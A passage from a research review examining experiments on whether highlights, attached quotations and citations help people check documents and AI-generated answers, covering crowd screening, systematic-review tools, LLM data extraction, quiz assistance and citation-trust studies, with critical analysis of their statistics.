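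To get highlights of varying quality, the researchers asked other workers to mark the passages that justified their answers. Two researchers then graded the 2,722 highlights. They rated a highlight good if it held enough information to lead a worker to the right answer, suboptimal if another passage would have helped more, neutral if it gave no help, and bad if it could lead to the wrong answer. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 across the three tasks.

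In the first experiment, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgments. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to six groups. One group saw no highlights. Four groups saw useful highlights (good or suboptimal) on 0, 33, 66 or 100% of the documents, and neutral or bad ones on the rest. The last group saw merged highlights, which marked a word more strongly if more people had chosen it. Each worker could judge up to 18 documents, and the instructions mentioned only that the highlights might help.

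| | Older adults | Social technology | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy, no highlights | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| Median accuracy, useful highlights on every document | 78% | 67% | 94% |
| Median time, no highlights | 12.75 s | 32.52 s | 15.62 s |
| Median time, fastest group with highlights | 12.41 s (merged) | 18.51 s (none useful) | 9.45 s (all useful) |

The six groups did not differ significantly on the older-adults task (p = 0.51), despite the 11-point difference. In the two abstract tasks, workers made only eight or nine judgments each, on average. One more correct answer could therefore raise a worker's accuracy by more than ten points, which makes the median a coarse measure. Useful highlights did not significantly improve on the unassisted baseline in any of the three tasks.

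Poor highlights reduced accuracy most clearly on the Amazon reviews. Workers with useful highlights on only a third of the reviews were significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one without highlights. On the social-technology task, the only significant difference was between workers with all useful highlights and those with all useless ones. Ramírez and colleagues conclude that bad highlighting can hurt accuracy. Their tests support this, but only on the Amazon reviews, the easiest task, were workers with poor highlights significantly less accurate than workers with none.

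The effect on speed was larger. When every document had useful highlights, workers were significantly faster than the baseline on the social-technology and Amazon tasks, but not on the older-adults task, probably because an age or a phrase such as "older adults" is easy to find without help. Ramírez and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which highlights helped people annotate privacy policies faster without changing their accuracy.

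### Useless highlights and mixed ones

On the Amazon reviews, workers were significantly more accurate when every review had useless highlights than when a third had useful highlights and the rest had useless ones. They were also faster when all the highlights were useless.

Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them and looked elsewhere in the text. When good and useless highlights are mixed, workers can't ignore them all without losing the good ones, or follow them all without sometimes going wrong, so they have to check whether each one is worth following, which takes time.

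This explanation is plausible, but speed is poor evidence for it. On the social-technology task, workers with useless highlights were the fastest but significantly less accurate than workers with useful highlights. Some of them may have given the abstracts less attention.

The researchers also broke down the social-technology results by the quality of the highlight on each abstract. They used the F1 score, which combines two measures:

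F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P (precision) is the share of abstracts marked relevant that are relevant, and R (recall) is the share of relevant abstracts that workers marked relevant. A perfect score is 1. Workers without highlights scored 0.717 over all the abstracts.

| Documents with useful highlights | Bad highlight | Neutral | Suboptimal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.700 | – | – |
| 33% | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.589 | 0.731 |
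| 66% | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.725 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.710 | 0.744 |

Neutral highlights did little harm, and good ones helped slightly at most. The low scores were mainly on abstracts whose highlights suggested the wrong answer. A designer who can't make every highlight good should therefore focus on avoiding misleading ones.

The scores for bad highlights probably exaggerate the damage, though, because F1 depends on the share of abstracts that are relevant. If workers are right 90% of the time on both relevant and irrelevant abstracts, F1 is 0.90 when half of the abstracts are relevant. When only one in ten is relevant, precision falls to 50% and F1 to 0.64. Misleading highlights may well be more common on irrelevant abstracts, where any passage that seems to be about social technology suggests the wrong answer.

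The scores also only partly fit the researchers' explanation. Workers shown bad highlights scored higher when all highlights were useless (0.333) than when a third were useful (0.178), as one would expect if they had stopped trusting the highlights. By the same reasoning, bad highlights should do the most damage when most highlights are useful, because workers then have good reason to trust them. But scores with bad highlights were highest in that group, at 0.551.

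### Longer pages and harder tasks

A second experiment used only long abstracts from the social-technology task and increased the workload. Some workers saw six abstracts per page instead of three, while others had twice as many pages. For workers shown highlights, five out of six abstracts had useful ones.

| | No highlights | Highlights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time, six abstracts per page | 23.43 s | 13.09 s | 44% |
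| Median time, twice as many pages | 31.45 s | 20.65 s | 34% |
| Median accuracy, both versions | 67% | 67% | – |

These abstracts had more than 2,150 characters, or at least 300 words, which would take well over a minute to read at 240 words a minute. Even workers without highlights must therefore have been skimming. That may be why the faster group was no less accurate, since the highlights replaced skimming rather than careful reading.

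Dropout weakens the comparison with six abstracts per page. After seeing the first page, 23% of workers assigned to the version without highlights went on to do the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to the version with them. Ramírez and colleagues point out that the workers who stayed without highlights may have been more committed, which could hide a gain in accuracy from highlights. Committed workers may also read for longer, so dropout could account for part of the ten-second difference. Highlights also saved substantial time in the version with more pages, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

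Highlights did not save more time on harder tasks. Ramírez and colleagues measured difficulty by workers' accuracy without highlights. The social-technology task (67%) was much harder than the Amazon task (94%), yet highlights reduced the median time by about 40% on both. The older-adults task was as hard as the social-technology task but showed no significant time saving. Three tasks are too few to rule out an effect of difficulty, and they also differed in other ways. The pattern suggests that highlights save time when the relevant passage is slow to find, whether or not the question is hard to answer.

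### Highlights chosen by software

The first two experiments used highlights that people had marked. In the third, 1,035 workers made 8,129 judgments using highlights from three programs built on 2018 and 2019 research. Two of the programs, BertSum and Refresh, picked a sentence that summarised the document, regardless of the question. The other, based on Google's BERT model, looked for the passage that answered the question.

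Between 18% and 62% of the programs' highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task. All three programs still made workers faster on the social-technology task. None significantly raised accuracy, and workers' combined F1 score was below the baseline with every program on every task. Even when the researchers kept only the best highlights from the three programs, F1 beat the baseline on just the older-adults task, by 0.863 to 0.858.

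Current models should choose better passages than these programs did, but they could still share one fault with the BERT program, which searched for evidence even when the document contained none. An abstract that had nothing to do with social technology could therefore get a highlight suggesting that it did. Ramírez and colleagues recommend highlighting a passage that shows what the paper is about, or highlighting nothing.

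They also suggest merging highlights from several independent people or programs. With merged human highlights, workers' F1 was slightly above the baseline on all three tasks. Most of the people had marked something useful, so the rare bad choices had little effect. Merging the three programs' highlights helped less because too many of them were poor.

### Judging bias in clinical trials

Systematic reviewers in medicine do a more demanding version of this work. They read reports of clinical trials and judge whether flaws in each trial's design could have distorted its results. For example, a trial is at higher risk of bias if patients knew which treatment they were getting. Reviewers usually record a passage from the report to justify each judgment, and two people normally assess each trial independently.

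*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) tested RobotReviewer, a program that uses machine-learning models that predate current language models. It highlights relevant passages in a trial report and suggests a verdict of either "low" or "high/unclear" risk for each of four possible sources of bias. Two-thirds of the 41 volunteers had completed at least five systematic reviews, and only five volunteers had completed none.

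Each volunteer assessed four randomly chosen reports, two with RobotReviewer's suggestions and two without. The average time per report was 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 seconds without, a difference of 8%. But the headline result is a saving of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 38%. The two figures differ because the researchers estimated the second from the logarithm of each time:

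log(time) = the reviewer's usual level + β (if assisted)

The relative time, e^β, was 0.75. This method compares each reviewer with their own usual speed and gives less weight to a few very slow assessments, which can dominate an ordinary average, so it gives a reasonable estimate of how much faster a typical assessment becomes. The 8% is a better estimate of a team's total time savings.

Reviewers kept 91% of the suggested verdicts. They left 62% of the highlights unchanged, edited 35% and replaced 4% completely. Soboczenski and colleagues take these edits, and the 12 minutes that reviewers still spent on each report, as evidence that people were not simply approving the suggestions. That is fair for the highlights, but the study had no gold labels, so it can't show whether reviewers kept the right verdicts. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the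 verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' study, wrong verdicts reduced fact-checkers' accuracy.

A later trial, *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022), did measure accuracy. Seven teams assessed 145 studies for reviews they were already carrying out. For each study, one of the two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form that RobotReviewer had already filled in, and the other received a blank form. Assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time with the prefilled form and 90.2% with the blank one.

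The trial was designed to test whether RobotReviewer's help made reviewers unacceptably less accurate, and the results indicated that it did not. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.5, so a fairly large loss is still possible. The effect on time was even less certain. RobotReviewer saved an average of 1.4 minutes per assessment, but the interval runs from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost. The average saving is close to the 69-second difference between the averages in the earlier study. The intervals are wide partly because eight of the 15 teams did not complete the trial.

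*Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022) reports on six reviewers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health who used RobotReviewer on 26 trials. Three had two years' experience or less, and three had at least nine. Both groups corrected a median of one of the program's four verdicts per trial. Overall, the reviewers accepted 83% of its verdicts. When two reviewers discussed their own verdicts to settle on a final answer, they kept 81% of them.

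Equal numbers of corrections don't mean equal accuracy, since one group could have changed verdicts that were wrong and the other verdicts that were right. Each group also had only three people. The groups differed more clearly in attitude, with less experienced reviewers generally liking RobotReviewer more and finding more uses for it, but the reviewers as a whole did not want to change their usual procedures. The study couldn't measure whether RobotReviewer saved time because neither project leader was willing to have some trials assessed without it.

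### Copying data from a paper with its source attached

Reviewers also copy results from each paper into a table, a step called data extraction. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* describes a 2019 crossover trial of Data Abstraction Assistant, tested without any AI. The software lets the person who enters a value mark its location in the paper, so that a second person can go straight there to check it. The trial compared this method with ordinary checking by a second person and with two people extracting the data independently. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report that the software saved time without making the data less accurate.

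In more recent studies, an AI system extracts the values first. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared human extraction with a method in which Claude models from 2023 and 2024 extracted the data and a person then checked it. The study covered 9,341 data items from 63 papers in six ongoing reviews.

| | People only | AI, checked by a person |
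|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Major errors | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Missed data | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Made-up data | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Median time per paper | 125 min | 84 min |

The last three rows come from a talk about the study, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025). In five of the six reviews, the AI-assisted method saved 26 to 78 minutes per paper. In the sixth, on nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, it took 85 minutes instead of 60. Gartlehner and colleagues caution that they had trouble tracking time consistently.

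This comparison tests the whole AI-assisted workflow, so most of the saving may come from having a completed table to correct, whether or not it includes quotations. Made-up values were slightly more common in the AI-assisted tables, even after a person had checked them. Requiring a quotation for every value, and using software to confirm that the quoted words appear in the paper, should make many such values easier to catch.

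In a smaller 2025 experiment, reported in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data with and without an AI system's answers. With the answers, accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, and the average time per task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds. The researchers said the answers weren't perfect but helped them find the relevant part of the paper. The results are encouraging, but this was only a pilot with two participants, who recorded their own times.

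Some current systems attach a quotation to every value. Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) built one such system, EviStreams, for reviews of dental and oral health research. A reviewer can open the exact sentence and page behind each entry, and must attach a new quotation when changing a value. Two reviewers check every paper without seeing each other's entries, and a third person settles any disagreement. However, both reviewers see the AI's value, so they can make the same mistake by accepting it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the value is correct than agreement between two people who started from a blank form.

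Kosuri and colleagues tested how well models from 2026 extracted the data, but not whether the quotations helped reviewers. Their error analysis suggests where quotations would help least. Of 298 genuine model errors, 138 were omissions, such as a missing row or a value wrongly marked as not reported. An omitted value has no quotation to check, so a reviewer has to search the paper to notice the omission. The other 160 errors put a value in the wrong context, such as the wrong treatment group or date. The quoted number can be in the paper, so the reviewer needs the surrounding table headings to see the mistake.

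Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, argues that linking each value to its source keeps checking from using up the time that AI saves. This is reasonable to expect, but the company's announcement includes no timing experiment to support it.

### Quiz experts and novices with the same help

None of these studies gave the same material to specialists and to crowd workers. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, came closer by having 30 quiz enthusiasts and 30 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk answer questions from the same set of 160. The game was Quizbowl, in which the question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. A player can interrupt at any point to answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one costs five, so a player with probability p of being right gains on average by answering when

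10p − 5(1 − p) > 0

which is true once p exceeds one third. Waiting brings easier clues, but in a competitive game it also gives opponents a chance to answer first.

A computer teammate offered three kinds of help, updated every four words of the question. It could list its ten best guesses with a score for each, show extracts from the Wikipedia pages or old quiz questions that best matched the clues, or highlight the words in the question that led to the match. When extracts were also shown, it highlighted the matching words there too. The software was a simple search program, far less capable than current AI systems. The researchers randomly varied the combination of help from question to question, so they could compare each player's results with and without each kind.

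Feng and Boyd-Graber then estimated how much each kind of help changed the chance of a right answer, allowing for the player's skill, the difficulty of the question and how early the player answered. They also checked whether two kinds of help were worth more together than separately:

extra effect = effect of both together − (effect of one + effect of the other)

Highlights helped experts most, and the retrieved extracts helped novices most. Combining the two had an additional positive effect for experts but no additional effect for novices. For novices, the additional effect of combining guesses with extracts was negative. The researchers suggest that experts know when they can look away from the question and can tell quickly whether an extract is relevant, while novices may have had too much to read.

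One difference in the results may have a simpler cause, since the heading above the extracts in the published example of the display names the computer's best guess. That guess is useful to someone who doesn't know the answer, however well they read the extract. Experts often know the answer already and may mainly need a sign that the computer is using the right clues, which highlights can provide.

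For a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, the extract mentioned his refusal to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War, which closely matched the clues. Three experts who saw it answered correctly before the question was half over. Without the extract, no expert answered correctly until 72% of the way through. Another question described a book by Copernicus with a preface titled *Ad Lectorem*. The extract noted that the preface "was not actually by him". Three experts, who had only seconds to read the extract, rejected the computer's correct guess, perhaps because the "not" made the extract seem to contradict it.

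Novices waited much longer than experts before answering when they worked without the computer's help. The help led them to answer at about the same point as experts, although less accurately. They got more questions right early on, but they also accepted bad suggestions that experts ignored. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much.

Two features of the design limit that conclusion. Experts played against one another, while novices played alone and needed only a positive score after at least twenty questions, so a novice who wanted to finish quickly had some reason to accept a plausible guess early. Experts also answered an average of 66 questions, compared with 20 for novices, so some of the apparent effect of expertise could come from practice with the display, including more chances to learn when the computer was reliable.

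### Knowledge, practice and the ability to reject bad help

The quiz results fit a finding from Ramírez and colleagues' screening experiments. Workers with highlights became less likely to make mistakes as they completed more pages, while workers without highlights showed no significant improvement. Using highlights well may take practice. The evidence is only suggestive, because a significant improvement in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers, by contrast, gained little from quotations once they were experienced. The screening workers already had the document and needed to learn which highlights to trust.

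Subject knowledge and practice at a task also help in different ways. A quiz expert can reject a wrong guess because they know the right answer. A systematic reviewer rarely knows in advance how a particular trial assigned its patients, so their experience mainly helps them know what to look for in the report. Reviewers therefore may not resist misleading highlights as well as the quiz experts resisted bad guesses.

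No study here gave specialists highlights of deliberately varied quality, as Ramírez and colleagues did with crowd workers. Soboczenski and colleagues recruited reviewers with a wide range of experience, but their main results combine all 41. Several of those reviewers worried about how the suggestions would affect their profession. One saw a "risk that reviewers would only focus on suggested text, not full text", and another thought the suggestions were good "so long as it doesn't make people lazy".

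## Highlighted support and the errors it lets through

Accurate highlights can also lead people to accept statements they should have questioned. In a 2025 experiment, students who saw the relevant facts highlighted judged answers about a quarter faster than students who read the same text without highlights, but they caught 54.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2% for the other group. In a 2026 experiment, people judged statements that some passages in the sources supported and others contradicted. They approved most of these statements whether or not the supporting passages were highlighted. Highlighting the contradicting passages as well roughly doubled the share they rejected.

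### Facts highlighted in a question and its answer

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT* (short for "highlighted chain of thought"), had language models mark up the step-by-step reasoning they write before a final answer. The model first copies out the question with numbered tags around the facts it needs, then writes its reasoning and tags each place where it uses one of those facts. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question. The highlights work much like attached quotations, with the question as the source.

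The answers in the user experiment came from models released in 2024. Half of the questions were arithmetic word problems, and half were about short passages and often required counting or adding. The researchers chose 60 right answers and 60 wrong ones. They made a second version of each by deleting the tags, so both groups read the same words and only the highlights differed.

The researchers randomly assigned 63 students to one version or the other. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each, and could not use scratch paper or outside help.

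| | Without highlights | With highlights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.38 s | 47.26 s | −15.12 s |
| Correct when the answer was right | 78.82% | 84.48% | +5.66 points |
| Correct when the answer was wrong | 72.21% | 54.83% | −17.38 points |
| Answers accepted, if half are wrong | About 53% | About 65% | About +12 points |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. Highlights made students more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, and the drop in accuracy on wrong answers counts as over-reliance.

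### The error rate at which highlights stop helping

If e is the share of answers that are wrong, highlights change overall accuracy by

5.66(1 − e) − 17.38e

percentage points. The change is zero when

e = 5.66 / (5.66 + 17.38) ≈ 0.25

Highlights therefore raise overall accuracy when fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong, and lower it when more are. If 10% are wrong, accuracy rises from 78.2% to 81.5%. If half are wrong, as in the experiment, it falls from 75.5% to 69.7%.

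Even below the break-even rate, more errors get through. The next table applies the students' accuracy to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 709 | 760 |
| Right answers rejected | 191 | 140 |
| Wrong answers caught | 72 | 55 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 45 |
| Judged correctly | 782 | 815 |

Highlights produce 33 more correct judgments but also let 17 more wrong answers pass the check, which raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 3.8% to 5.6%. The odds that an accepted answer is wrong rise by about half whatever the model's error rate. Those odds are proportional to (1 − a_w) / a_c, where a_w and a_c are raters' accuracy on wrong and right answers, and that ratio rises from 0.35 to 0.53.

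Overall accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. If accepting a wrong answer costs w times as much as rejecting a right one, the break-even rate becomes

e = 5.66 / (5.66 + 17.38w)

With w = 3, it is about 10%. An organisation that employs raters mainly to catch errors would therefore need a fairly accurate model for these highlights to be worth using.

Nguyen and colleagues made a similar calculation for 17 sets of questions, using each model's accuracy on each set. They estimated that highlights would make people 3.33 points more accurate on average, but 2.2 points less accurate on SpartQA, a set of questions about the relative positions of objects. The models got 28 to 41% of the SpartQA questions wrong even when they used the tags, which is above the break-even rate.

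The average gain of 3.33 points probably overstates how much highlights help raters. Writing the tags also made the models more accurate, and the estimates include that benefit. On a set of algebra questions, for example, one model's accuracy rose from 81% without tags to 96% with them, and the estimated gain in human accuracy was 5.8 points. If the model's accuracy had stayed at 81%, the highlights alone would have added about 1.4 points.

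### Spread between students and the two-minute limit

Students' scores on wrong answers varied widely. The published spread around the average was 30 points with highlights and 22 without. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each student saw only about five wrong answers, so a single judgment could change a score by 20 points.

If these figures are standard deviations and the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error is roughly ±13 points on the 17-point loss and ±12 points on the 5.7-point gain. The loss is fairly well supported, but the true gain could be zero, in which case highlights would not improve overall accuracy at any error rate. If the gain were at the top of its range, the break-even error rate would be about 50%. The 25% figure is a best estimate from one small experiment and is too uncertain to use as a design rule.

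The researchers' treatment of timeouts adds to the doubt about the gain. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the student as having judged the answer "incorrect", reasoning that someone who couldn't verify an answer in two minutes had little confidence in it. A timeout therefore counted as an accurate judgment if the answer was wrong and as an error if it was right. Students without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would push both differences in the direction the researchers found.

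This rule could explain all of the accuracy gain on right answers but only a small part of the loss on wrong ones. Suppose the two groups judged equally well, but the group without highlights ran out of time on an extra 7% of answers. Its accuracy would be about six points lower on right answers, which matches the apparent benefit of highlights. On wrong answers, its accuracy would be only about three points higher, much less than the observed 17. To explain both the gain and the loss, timeouts would have to be much more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

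### Wrong answers that students accepted

One arithmetic problem describes a fog bank that takes 241 minutes to cover every 5 miles of a city 85 miles across. The model correctly divides the city into 17 stretches of 5 miles, but then gives 17 × 241 as 4,100 minutes instead of 4,097. In another problem, Arash has 90 towards a music festival that costs 420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model works out the club's share as 84 but forgets to subtract it, and answers 330 instead of 246.

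In both cases, the model took the right numbers from the question but made a mistake afterwards. Highlights can show that a number was copied correctly, but not whether the model then used it correctly. A student who takes the matching colours to mean the answer has been checked will miss the error.

In another kind of error, the highlights drew attention to only some of the relevant facts. One question was how many field goals a kicker scored in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted kicks of 46 and 19 yards and answered two, but it missed a game-ending 37-yard kick later in the passage. These examples, which Nguyen and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem, don't show how common each kind of mistake was or whether students without highlights would have caught it.

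The same researchers also tested six AI judges on 500 answers, with and without the tags, and found no consistent effect. One judge, Llama 3.2 90B, detected 12.4 percentage points more of the wrong answers with the tags. Results from human raters may therefore not apply to AI raters, or vice versa.

### Documents that both support and contradict a statement

When an answer draws on several documents, one may support it and another may contradict it. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, built a program that finds both kinds of evidence for each sentence of an answer. For their user experiment, they took the highlights from human annotators' labels instead of the program's output, to keep the program's mistakes out of the comparison. They also registered their hypotheses publicly in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

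Thirty Prolific workers from English-speaking countries each completed 15 tasks. In every task, they saw an answer of two to four sentences beside the full text of the documents it cited. A third of the tasks had no highlights. In another third, clicking on a sentence highlighted its supporting passages in green. In the rest, clicking also highlighted contradicting passages in red. The researchers varied which tasks appeared in which condition, and in what order.

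Workers chose whether to include each sentence as it stood. Fifteen of the 35 sentences had only supporting evidence, and the correct choice was to include them. The other 20 were disputed, meaning the documents both supported and contradicted them. The correct choice was to leave these out, because including them unchanged would ignore the conflict.

| | Documents only | Support highlighted | Support and contradiction highlighted |
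|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on sentences with only support | About 73% | About 78% | 85.8% |
| Correct on disputed sentences | 27.9% | 23.4% | 51.9% |
| Average time per task | 114.2 s | 90.7 s | 116.9 s |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published differences. Adding red highlights raised accuracy on disputed sentences by 28.5 points over green highlights alone (p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers had named this comparison in advance as the most important. The 24-point improvement over documents without highlights was also significant.

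Accuracy on disputed sentences was 4.5 points lower with supporting highlights than with none, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.135 before correction). The published effect size implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 6. Chu and colleagues call the possible harm a "false-completeness bias", meaning that people mistake the highlighted support for all the relevant evidence. The experiment suggests this bias but doesn't establish it. If the true effect is as small as the one they measured, a study would need about 300 people to detect it reliably.

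Supporting highlights also had little room to make workers worse at noticing conflicts. Workers with only the documents included 73% of the sentences that had only support and 72% of the disputed ones, so on average they didn't distinguish between them. With green highlights, workers included 78% and 77%, which is slightly more of both kinds, and were no better at noticing conflicts. A harder test of supporting highlights would use documents in which unassisted readers can find most of the contradictions.

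The design may also have hidden some harm. Every worker used all three displays, and workers who had already seen red highlights knew that the documents could disagree. A worker who saw only green highlights might be less suspicious.

### Disputed statements and false ones

A disputed statement can still be true. People wrote the original answers, which had good support. Natural contradictions were so rare that annotators wrote the contradicting passages for 3,246 of the 3,340 contradicting sentence pairs in the full collection. For example, one statement correctly said that the drug CPX-351 is approved for certain kinds of acute myeloid leukaemia, and the annotators added a document saying it was approved for a different leukaemia. A worker who knew the drug could reasonably trust the correct source, include the statement and lose a point.

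The 27.9% and 23.4% therefore measure how often people withheld a disputed statement, and are weak evidence of how well they can recognise a false one. Someone could also have seen the conflict and decided that the supporting source was more credible, which may partly explain why workers still included 48% of the disputed sentences when a click showed them the contradiction in red. Others may have clicked without reading.

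The gain from red highlights may come partly from the colour itself. Under the scoring rule, workers were supposed to leave out any contradicted sentence, so red gave away the correct choice. They could have scored well by following the colour without comparing the passages. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the colour from the effect of being shown where the conflict was. The experiment also didn't include false alarms, where a red highlight marks a passage that doesn't contradict the sentence.

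A working system would make such mistakes and also miss some conflicts. The researchers' program found about 88% of the contradicting pairs in its test data, but only 18 of the 24 that had occurred naturally. If people learn to expect a red highlight wherever sources disagree, they may assume that sources agree when they don't see one.

### The time cost of showing both sides

Tasks took 23.5 seconds less (about 21%) with supporting highlights than with the documents alone. The evidence for this difference is moderate (p = 0.018, uncorrected for the three time comparisons). When contradicting highlights were added, tasks took 26.2 seconds longer than with supporting highlights alone (p = 0.052), which was about as long as with no highlights.

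Chu and colleagues suggest that the red highlights made people examine conflicts they would otherwise have skipped. They also point out that the documents were short, so workers without highlights had little text to search. Highlights for both kinds of evidence might save time in longer documents, but they haven't tested this.

Showing both kinds of evidence helped workers with disputed sentences. They left out almost twice as many as when they saw no evidence, and took 2.7 seconds more per task, a difference well within chance. Workers were faster with supporting highlights, but their accuracy did not detectably improve on either kind of sentence.

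### Highlights on the source page itself

Highlights don't always make people worse at catching errors. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a later study by members of the group behind HoT, tested a browser extension that highlights evidence on the web page where the AI found it. Ninety-two students checked answers from Google's Gemini models, some about a single long page and others about tasks that an AI agent had carried out across several pages. Each student had up to three minutes for each of eight tasks, four with highlights and clickable references and four without. The researchers balanced right and wrong answers across the conditions.

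| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 65% | 77% |
| Correct when the answer was right | 71% | 86% |
| Correct when the answer was wrong | 60% | 70% |
| Average time when the answer was right | 82 s | 71 s |
| Average time when the answer was wrong | 76 s | 77 s |

The overall improvement was significant (p < 0.01). The ten-point gain on wrong answers is less certain, with a margin of error of about ten points if the judgments were independent, but a loss as large as the one in the HoT experiment is very unlikely. Because accuracy rose on both correct and wrong answers, these results imply no break-even error rate.

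The times are harder to trust. The paper gives overall averages of 73 seconds without highlights and 67 with them, but each is lower than the corresponding averages for both right and wrong answers. If they came from the same trials, the overall average would fall between those two. The pattern is still informative, because students saved time only when the answer was right, as we would expect if they used the highlights to check answers instead of simply accepting them.

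Several differences could explain why this experiment came out better than HoT. In HoT, the highlights were in the model's own text, including its copy of the question. With PageGuide, students could click through to the original page and see the surrounding text or picture. If an answer says that a recreation centre closes at 8 p.m. and its reference leads to a timetable entry of "4–9p", the student can see the error, whereas highlighting "241 minutes" doesn't reveal a faulty multiplication in the same way.

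PageGuide also gave students evidence they might not otherwise have had. For tasks covering several pages, it saved screenshots and other evidence from the agent's steps. Without this help, 15% of participants said they couldn't confirm what the agent had done, and one described seeing only the output. In the HoT experiment, both groups had all the facts in front of them, so highlights could only change where they looked and how much they trusted the answer. The PageGuide result therefore combines the benefit of highlights with the benefit of having the evidence.

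### Two ways to misread a highlight

The HoT and eTracer experiments point to two different mistakes. Readers may take a highlight as a sign that the answer is correct, although it only shows where a fact came from. The fog-bank problem makes this mistake easy because everything highlighted is accurate and the error is in the calculation. Readers may also assume that the highlighted passages are all the evidence that matters and stop looking, which is an easy mistake to make with the field-goal question and the disputed sentences. Neither experiment asked people what they thought the highlights meant, so both explanations are inferred from the pattern of errors.

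These mistakes differ from the harm that Ramírez and colleagues found in their screening tasks, which came from highlighting irrelevant or misleading passages. Choosing better passages would help there. It would not help with the fog-bank problem, and it would help with disputed sentences only if the system also looked for evidence against its own answer.

Shortening the evidence isn't enough to make people accept more answers. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only three paragraphs accepted fewer answers than those who saw the full article. The paragraphs contained no highlights and no argument for the answer. A highlight chosen by the answering model is closer to an argument, since it marks a passage as the reason for a particular claim.

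In the same experiment, people trusted the article, the paragraphs and the AI explanations about equally, and that trust was almost unrelated to how many answers they accepted (a correlation of 0.06). Their trust in the AI that had produced the answers was much more closely related to acceptance (0.57). Supporting material may therefore influence people by making the answering system seem reliable, even if they don't trust the material itself any more than usual. But Irons and colleagues measured trust at the end, so accepting many answers could instead have led people to conclude that the AI was good.

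The two misreadings need different remedies. Contradicting passages can warn a reader that the evidence is incomplete, as the red highlights did. An error of reasoning may have no contradicting passage to show, so the reader has to check the step itself. In the fog-bank problem, that means redoing the multiplication, which the students had to do in their heads under a two-minute limit.

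## Citations that raise trust without raising accuracy

A citation can raise trust even among people who never read it. In two experiments from 2024, people trusted AI answers slightly more when the answers had citations, and in the larger one, replacing a good link with a bad one made no detectable difference to trust. Neither measured whether people judged the answers correctly. A third experiment did, and links to good sources made people more accurate, but also more confident when the AI was wrong.

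### Trust in answers with relevant and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 Prolific workers each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got relevant citations, which software had found by searching Google for the text of the finished answer. Others got random ones, taken from other people's questions.

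Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After allowing for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

The paper says that citations increased trust even when they were random, but a gain of 0.13 points is weak evidence for that. The margin of error would be about 0.2 points if all the ratings were independent, and it is larger because each person gave ten ratings.

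The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. Participants pointed at a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. On the rest, relevant and random citations looked the same. Seeing a random address would have had to lower trust by nearly three points to produce the whole gap, but trust averaged 7.55 on those answers, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups, which makes the 0.39 less certain too.

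Participants trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. Ding and colleagues had predicted this, based on a theory that people monitor what they don't trust. Seeing an irrelevant address could also lower trust, but participants who had seen one didn't rate the next few answers detectably lower. When participants had checked an answer's random citations, they trusted it no more than answers without citations. But a check here means only that someone saw a web address, and some people may have moved the mouse over a citation number by accident.

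### One bad link among the references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read nine answers that Google's AI search had given in January 2024, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them.

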